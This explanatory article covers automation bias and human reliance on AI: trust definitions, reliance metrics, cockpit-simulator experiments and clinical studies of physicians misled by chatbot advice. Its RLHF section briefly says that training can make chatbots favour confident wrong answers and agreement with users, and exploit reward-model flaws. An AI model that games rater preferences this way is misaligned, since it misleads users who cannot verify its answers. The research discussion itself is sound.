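# User trust, automation bias and the design of AI tools for public acceptance

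## What trust, reliance and automation bias mean, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output in place of one's own search and checking. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how pilots and students in flight simulators used warning displays and flight computers. It now matters for chatbots, which answer nearly any question in fluent prose whether or not the answer is right. Unlike cockpit alarms, chatbots are trained and selected partly on which answers people like, so new models tend to have whatever traits made earlier answers convincing or pleasant to readers.

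Researchers separate three things that people lump together in ordinary speech: what a person feels about a system, what the person does with its output, and how good the system is. They do this because one often changes without the others.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is at the task. Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it, but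 they have to observe what people do to measure reliance, and test the system against known answers to measure trustworthiness.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a model by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

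A rival definition makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See acknowledged that this was the most widely used definition when they wrote, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, still adopts it. Lee and See objected that this willingness is an intention, and that workload, self-confidence and many other factors also affect intentions, so a researcher who calls the intention "trust" cannot tell what trust itself contributed. Their objection seems right for this subject, because much of the evidence concerns people who follow systems they claim not to trust.

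Trust can also rest on different things, which Lee and See group into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A person can think a chatbot performs well but distrust its maker's purposes, so their answer to a general question about "trusting AI" may depend on which they have in mind.

Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches a system's capability, as overtrust when it exceeds that capability, and as distrust when it falls short. They also say that trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and low functional specificity if it attaches to the whole system and ignores what each part does well. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally to translate a menu and to cite a court case shows low functional specificity, even if their average level of trust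 is about right.

Much of the later literature and most studies of chatbots apply the term "calibration" to confidence. A speaker who claims to be 80% sure is well calibrated if about 80% of such claims turn out to be right. The same test applies to people's judgments of their own performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares the number of tasks participants thought they had got right with the number they did get right. A person who guessed 12 but scored 8 overestimated by 4, which counts as overconfidence.

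### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for how people use automation and what goes wrong. Use is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this affects the people who have to work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so whoever built and installed the system is partly responsible for users' errors.

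Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Automation bias produces two types of error. In a commission error, a person follows an aid's wrong advice, such as when a physician accepts a mistaken diagnosis from a chatbot. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone reading an X-ray overlooks a fracture that the software left unmarked. With chatbots, commission errors are easier to study than omission errors because the user can accept or reject a wrong statement on the screen. But users can also make omission errors, for example by missing a dangerous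 drug interaction that the chatbot's answer left out.

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and automation bias is one explanation for it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists automation bias alongside complacency as a source of the belief that the system knows better. A person can also check an answer carefully and still accept a wrong one because they don't know enough about the subject to spot the error. The outcome looks the same in a table of results whether or not the person checked, but a reminder to check would help only someone who hadn't.

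### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. One way to measure it is to count how often people's final answers match right advice and how often they depart from wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count includes cases where the person already had the right answer and the AI merely confirmed it, so nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

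Their remedy is to collect an answer before the advice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues set aside every question on which the first answer and the advice agreed, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance**: of the questions where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
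- **Relative self-reliance**: of the questions where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

An invented example shows how these measures work. A person and an AI each answer 100 questions with two possible answers. Both are right on 55, only the person is right on 15, only the AI is right on 25, and both are wrong on 5, so the person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. After seeing the AI's answers, the person switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 25 questions where only the AI was right, and keeps their own answer on 6 of the 15 where only they were right.

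| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, set aside | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement, set aside | 5 |

Relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.40. Final accuracy is 55 + 20 + 6 = 81, compared with 80 for always following the AI and 95 for a person who always knew whom to believe. When the AI's advice is right, the simpler count of how often the final answer matches it gives a higher figure, 75 of 80 questions or 94%, because most of those matches are the 55 questions on which the person already agreed with the AI.

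Schemmer and colleagues also define appropriate reliance as a state that a person either reaches or doesn't. A person reaches it if they do better with the AI's advice than they do alone and better than the AI does alone. The person in the example meets this standard by one question, despite giving up a right answer nine times out of fifteen. The standard is lenient, and the two ratios are more informative than whether someone meets it.

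Some researchers combine the ratios into one number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests ways of improving people's reliance on language models, divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. In this example, the result is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33. A result above 1 means the person is more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice. But somebody who followed 8% of right advice and 6% of wrong advice would also get 1.33, despite ignoring almost all of the AI's advice.

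### An objection from decision theory

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition has a deeper confusion. If the person in the example resists wrong advice in 4 cases instead of 6, the final score drops to 79. Always following the AI would have earned 80, so the person seems to rely on it too little. But 11 of the person's avoidable mistakes come from accepting wrong advice and only 5 from refusing right advice, so the person also seems to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in the published literature, where human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone but the main loss came from people accepting its errors.

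One approach separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. It defines the reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares this with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

The original example has 40 disagreements. If we generously assume that the information on the screen is enough to settle all of them, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 25 cases where it is right and scores 95. The actual person follows it in 29 cases, 20 rightly and 9 wrongly, and so over-relies by this definition as well. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 29 times would follow it in all 25 cases where it is right and in 4 where it is wrong, scoring 91. The person scores 81, 14 points below the perfect 95. Following the AI too often accounts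 for 4 of those points, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 10.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may lower how often people follow its advice, which addresses the 4 points. It doesn't help them tell good advice from bad, which accounts for the 10 points, and it gains nothing if it makes people refuse right and wrong advice equally often. The ideal score of 95 rests on a generous assumption, because in real tasks users have no way to spot some of the AI's errors. The true ideal is therefore lower, and part of what looks like poor judgement is missing information.

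### What the measures have shown, and on whom

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighted the words in the review that had most influenced the verdict. People who saw only the verdict corrected 30% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right and kept 72% of their right first answers when it was wrong. For people who also saw the highlighted words, these figures were 39% and 69%. The difference between 72% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

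So explanations led people to take more good advice without measurably increasing how much bad advice they took. The evidence is thin because the gain was exactly at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05). The design was also unusual. The classifier was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half, which gave them enough errors to study. Participants couldn't have known this, because they got no figures on the AI's performance and no feedback during the main task. Their reluctance to take the AI's advice is therefore hard to generalize to a product that is usually right and that people use every day.

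The wider literature has similar limits. Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and found 22 that met their criteria. Of these, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and 7 used a simulated AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and ten reported relative AI reliance, so results often can't be compared across studies.

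The two-stage format also fits chatbots poorly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the experiments on AI advice that multiplied from about 2020 typically used models that output a single label, such as "fake" or "genuine". A chatbot's answer may contain ten claims, eight of them right, and the reader may accept three and forget the rest. The reader may also have had no first answer of their own. Most researchers fit such exchanges into the two-stage format by asking questions with one right answer, but this leaves out much of what people use chatbots for.

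### Stated trust against actual use

Trust scores predict reliance only to a degree, so a questionnaire cannot replace measures of behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trust and intended belief followed the AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means the scores account for about 18% of the variation in following advice. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlighted words took more of the right advice, yet their average trust was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.45 for those who saw none. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust and confidence scores do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

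Surveys of the public also show a loose link between trust and use, though some figures that seem to show this do not. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults ever use chatbots. Among those who don't, 76% said that distrust of the accuracy of the answers was a reason (45% a major one and 30% a minor one, with the difference due to rounding). This is roughly what Lee and See would predict, since people who distrust chatbots avoid them. But more non-users cited lack of interest (83%) and worry about personal information (79%).

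Some people use AI regularly even though they are wary of trusting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The consultancy KPMG paid for part of the study, which the university team ran independently. In the survey, 66% of respondents said they use AI regularly and 54% said they were wary of trusting it. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have said both.

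Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures are self-reported. The first measures lack of checking rather than overreliance, since the unchecked output may well have been right, but the second suggests that some of it was overreliance. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap between wariness and use to what people have in mind when they answer. In their account, people doubt the safety and ethics of AI systems (purpose, in Lee and See's terms) but trust their technical ability (performance) and use them for the practical benefit.

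Several American polls from 2026, gathered in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), fit that reading. The share of adults who had used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in Pew's poll, and 24% used them daily. In a CNN poll, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. The health research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans turned to AI at least monthly for health information. Of these users, 56% felt confident they could tell whether the information was true, though opinion polls cannot measure whether that confidence is calibrated.

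### How ratings train a model

Users' attitudes and habits matter more because they also affect the model, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training method makes a chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer people rate highly. It usually starts from a model that can already write fluent text.

Preference data consists of a large number of paired comparisons. In each one, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The rater may be a paid contractor, an ordinary user or an AI model.

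A list of choices does not yet say how good any one answer is. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

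The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 point, and 88% if A leads by 2. The formula also gives the lead from votes. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, A leads by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 points.

Nobody can collect votes on every answer a chatbot might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to supply the scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected, by minimising the average of

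$$-\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

over the preference data. The reward model can then score answers that no person has ever read, on the strength of whatever features went with winning in the past.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would push it toward odd text that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

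$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the chatbot back. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot on the comparisons directly, with the same formula underneath.)

In this procedure, the only information about whether an answer is true comes from the raters. Suppose a confident wrong answer beats a hesitant right one in 60 of 100 comparisons because most raters could not check them. The wrong answer gets the lead of 0.41, the same lead it would have got if it had been better. The reward model may then give higher scores in general to confident answers and to anything else raters favour, such as agreement with the user. Expert raters with time to verify each claim would reduce the problem, but they are slow and expensive, and experts disagree on some questions.

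Companies also evaluate finished models with A/B tests, in which they give different users different versions and compare ratings and usage. A common measure of usage is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week. In the terms above, ratings come closest to measuring trust, and the return rate measures use. To measure appropriate reliance, a company would also have to know which answers were right and what users would have done without them.

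## The first experiments: pilots, students and automated aids

Researchers working with flight simulators decided in advance when an automated aid would fail, and they could give the same task to people who had no aid. Companies usually lack the information this provided when they test chatbots on users.

In a 1992 simulator study of electronic checklists, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave airline crews contradictory evidence of engine damage. The automated system pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments to the other. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. Automation meant to reduce human error seemed to have produced a new kind.

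### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they watched gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Eight flights of about eight minutes each contained 100 of these events.

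Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. It failed 12 times. On six events it displayed nothing, and not responding was an omission error. On six others it displayed an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and following it was a commission error. The researchers told these students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

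| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The omission errors, or missed events, are stronger evidence than the commission errors, or wrong instructions followed, because both groups faced the same events. The commission errors have no such baseline because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

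Students with the aid still responded correctly to five more events overall. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on about one event in five would have had no net benefit, though students would probably behave differently with a worse aid. A mostly reliable aid can therefore improve people's overall performance while leading them to make errors they wouldn't have made alone.

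The students underestimated the monitor's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at 81% on average. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, and they guessed 82%. Yet they over-relied on it in the same session, which is hard to explain if overreliance simply comes from too much trust.

### Professional pilots and the false fire alarm

Students might be careless in a way that trained pilots are not, so Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

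Aviation Today reported that almost all of them shut down an engine, even though they knew the correct procedure. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Any survey that asks people whether they checked a computer's output may therefore be unreliable, because people can sincerely report a check they never made.

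The study of pilots cannot show how much of the error automation caused, since every pilot used it. A fire warning is also unusual advice, because hesitating over a real fire could be disastrous. Still, the study shows that expertise does not protect people from automation bias.

### Why steady reliability lowers vigilance

The students in the first experiment had a joystick task competing for their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already shown how much competing tasks matter. In their study, forty people completed four half-hour sessions in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

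After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the routine detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for the missed failures. People neglected the routine when they had other tasks and no new reason to watch it.

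The likely reason is that when an aid behaves the same way for 20 minutes, the operator learns little from each check, while every glance immediately takes attention away from steering. If the aid's performance keeps changing, the operator's estimate of it goes out of date, so checking again is worthwhile. Making an aid more consistent can therefore leave people less prepared for the failures that remain.

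Some of this neglect is sensible. An operator who checked everything would gain nothing from the aid, and the right amount of checking depends on how often the aid fails and how serious a missed failure would be. Infrequent checking is a mistake only if it falls below that amount, and we cannot tell from a detection score alone whether it does.

### Explanations for skipping the check

In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka gave several explanations for automation bias. People save effort where they can, and an aid offers a short cut. They also slack off when they share a task, as they do when clapping in a group, and they may treat the computer as a member of the team. Sharing the task may also make them feel less responsible for the result. People also tend to obey authorities, and a computer can seem like one if they believe it is smarter than they are.

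The student experiment offers some evidence for the idea about responsibility. Students' agreement that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" correlated at 0.66 with commission errors and 0.44 with omission errors. But they answered after the flights, so a student who had relied on the monitor may have been describing what they did rather than why.

The effort explanation predicts that people never look at the contrary evidence, while the authority explanation predicts that they look at it but defer to the automation anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias, and associates the weak form with negligence.

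Skitka tried to separate the two by giving participants the gauge readings, so they didn't have to look for them. In one written scenario, 70 students imagined that a computer indicated a problem in one engine while the gauges indicated a problem in the other. The students saw how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant averaged −0.01 and 0.04. People mostly followed the more reliable source and had no general preference for the computer.

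These scenarios did show a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to favour whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, more strongly when a mistake could release radioactivity. This preference may have inflated the number of commission errors in the simulators, where the aid typically recommended action when the instruments indicated that none was needed.

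The scenarios support saving effort as an explanation more than deferring to authority, but they leave out the time pressure and competing tasks that made checking difficult. A later simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that believing the aid had better judgment also played a role. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and centred their explanation on attention. They argued that missing an aid's silent failures and obeying its wrong advice are overlapping problems, both of which arise partly because attention is elsewhere. Their explanation also covers people who look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, and a rule requiring them to look would not help them much.

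### Accountability, training and a second person

Making people answer for their decisions should help if they skip checks because they feel less responsible, but the results are mixed. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of their pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of the condition they were assigned to, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In the 2000 experiment, students who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. A possible explanation for the difference is that professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

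Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, all with a fallible monitor, and found no significant difference between the two groups in either type of error. This was a demanding test of teamwork because the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they watched the instruments. But real co-pilots have other duties too, and a second person who is also busy may be a weaker safeguard than people expect.

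The same experiment compared three kinds of training:

- Students who learned that they *could* verify the monitor's instructions followed 3.84 of the 6 wrong ones on average.
- Students who learned that they *must* verify them followed 3.31.
- Students who also learned about automation bias, and the two errors it leads to, followed 2.59.

Only the last group did reliably better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no measurable effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because a silent failure, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people no cue to remember their training.

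Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion is compatible with a reduction of about a third, since even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A separate line of research seemed to find the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results were less likely to choose the model, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar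 mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) replied with *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

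The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model's results were also willing to use it. Much therefore depends on whether people have seen an algorithm's mistakes. It also matters whether the alternative is their own judgment or a stranger's, and how much control they keep. In a follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

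Yet the students in the flight simulator knew that their monitor made mistakes, and they followed it anyway. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues asked for a deliberate choice between two forecasters, with money at stake and the model's record fresh in mind. The simulator students instead made dozens of quick decisions about whether to look away from the joystick, and each time it was easier not to. They never deliberately chose whether to use the monitor. A person could well refuse an algorithm in the first situation and over-rely on it in the second.

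The other difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true results, whereas a student who obeyed a false instruction without looking at the gauges had no obvious way of finding out it was false. Errors put people off only if they notice them, and automation bias makes that less likely.

### From cockpit alarms to chatbots

The account of attention is the part of this research that applies most easily to chatbots. People often consult a chatbot while trying to finish something else, and checking its answer takes time away from that task. When its answers are usually right, people have little reason to check them, and the errors they miss don't change their habits.

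The error rates from the simulator do not carry over to chatbots. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and described research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as still limited. In the simulator, the same screen showed a reading that the researchers had guaranteed was correct. A chatbot user may have to search for evidence, judge whether the source is reliable, and understand a subject they asked about because they didn't know it. That makes checking much harder and probably less common. However, the user can ask a follow-up question or request a source, which the students could not do.

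The cockpit aids also gave short signals and did not converse, explain their reasoning or compliment the pilot, so these experiments cannot show what those behaviors add to automation bias. The researchers chose when the aids would fail without regard to what the students liked, whereas raters' preferences help shape a chatbot's errors.

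## Physicians who were given wrong advice by a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* provides a test of the cockpit findings on trained professionals, with an aid that writes in sentences. Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used in ChatGPT. They planted errors in some of the recommendations given to half of the physicians.

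All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, could use ordinary reference sources and did not have to look at the chatbot's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, calls the errors clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

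Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. Participants listed three possible diagnoses and earned one point for each plausible one, plus up to two points for the findings that supported it and up to two for those against it. Naming the best diagnosis earned up to two points, and proposing sensible next steps earned more. Most of the points therefore reward reasoning, and a physician who copied a mistaken list of diagnoses could lose points in several parts of the score. The researchers separately reported how often the top diagnosis was right.

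| Average per case | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw averages differ by 11.6 and 14.4 points, somewhat less than the adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model. Each group had only 22 physicians, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval would be a serious loss.

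These averages also understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they scored about 62% on the three altered ones, 23 points below the 85% of the group with error-free advice. By the same arithmetic, they still named the right disease in about 62% of the altered cases. Both estimates would be off if physicians who spotted one error then became suspicious of good advice as well. Wrong advice therefore lowered performance considerably, but physicians didn't always copy it, and some never consulted it.

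### Whether the bias is specific to machines

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows how wrong information affects anyone's reasoning, rather than a bias specific to advice from machines. Physicians who had read the same error in a textbook or heard it from a colleague might have made just as many mistakes.

These questions can't be answered from this trial because it had no group without AI and no group that received the same advice from a human. Both groups received advice from the same chatbot, and the only difference was whether the advice was right.

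A group without AI would have provided a baseline. If unaided physicians had scored 73%, an adviser that was wrong half the time would have left physicians no worse off on average than having no adviser. If they had scored 85%, the correct advice would not have helped on average, and the wrong advice would have caused the whole drop. Neither result would settle the objection, which is about who gives the advice. Testing that would require giving some physicians the same errors, word for word, under a human colleague's name. Any extra loss in score among physicians who thought the advice came from a machine would be specific to machine advice.

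*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how physicians responded to chest X-ray advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

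Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference in either group. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much, so their stated distrust did not protect them from its errors.

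This favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but doesn't prove them right. Failing to find a difference between the labels is weaker evidence than showing that they are equivalent, and a later experiment with the same X-ray materials did find a difference. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians diagnosed more accurately when they believed that correct advice came from an AI. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, which can argue for its diagnosis at length and answer follow-up questions.

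*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions like those in the US licensing exam. One group worked alone, another read reliable explanations from a language model, and a third read authoritative but flawed explanations. The reliable explanations produced no improvement, while the flawed ones lowered accuracy below that of the students who worked alone. Students' confidence also rose with the model's assistance, and those who read flawed explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

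The objection is right about what the Pakistani trial can show, and the X-ray evidence suggests that much of the effect would also appear with a human adviser. "Overreliance" is the safer word for the result, because the scores do not show whether the physicians who accepted a wrong recommendation had checked it first.

Whether physicians would have believed a colleague just as readily matters for the choice of remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient. If physicians defer to any plausible diagnosis they see early, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem, and having them write down their own diagnosis before they see the chatbot's may help more.

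### Experience and training as protection

Expertise should help people recognise bad suggestions. The best-known test of this is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the grades themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

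| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were correct, so experience made a difference only when they were wrong. Wrong suggestions still lowered the accuracy of very experienced readers by 37 percentage points, compared with 60 for inexperienced readers. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were also more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. In a screening programme, such errors would lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

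The differences Dratsch and colleagues found are large, but like the Pakistani trial, their study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the results don't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images without AI suggestions. The test was also unusual, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then a series in which 30% were wrong.

Later studies that did include unaided readings found smaller effects, and in one case none among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the software falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they read alone and only 23% when they saw the marks. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%.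 For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times. Each group contributed only 30 of these readings, which is too few to rule out a modest effect on experts.

Results are similar in radiography, where the user may see a heatmap over the image and a classification of normal or abnormal. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

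Less experienced readers' accounts of their own decisions suggest one way this happens. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had revised an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed a grade, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. These self-reports deserve some caution, because the pilots in the simulator "remembered" cues that were never there.

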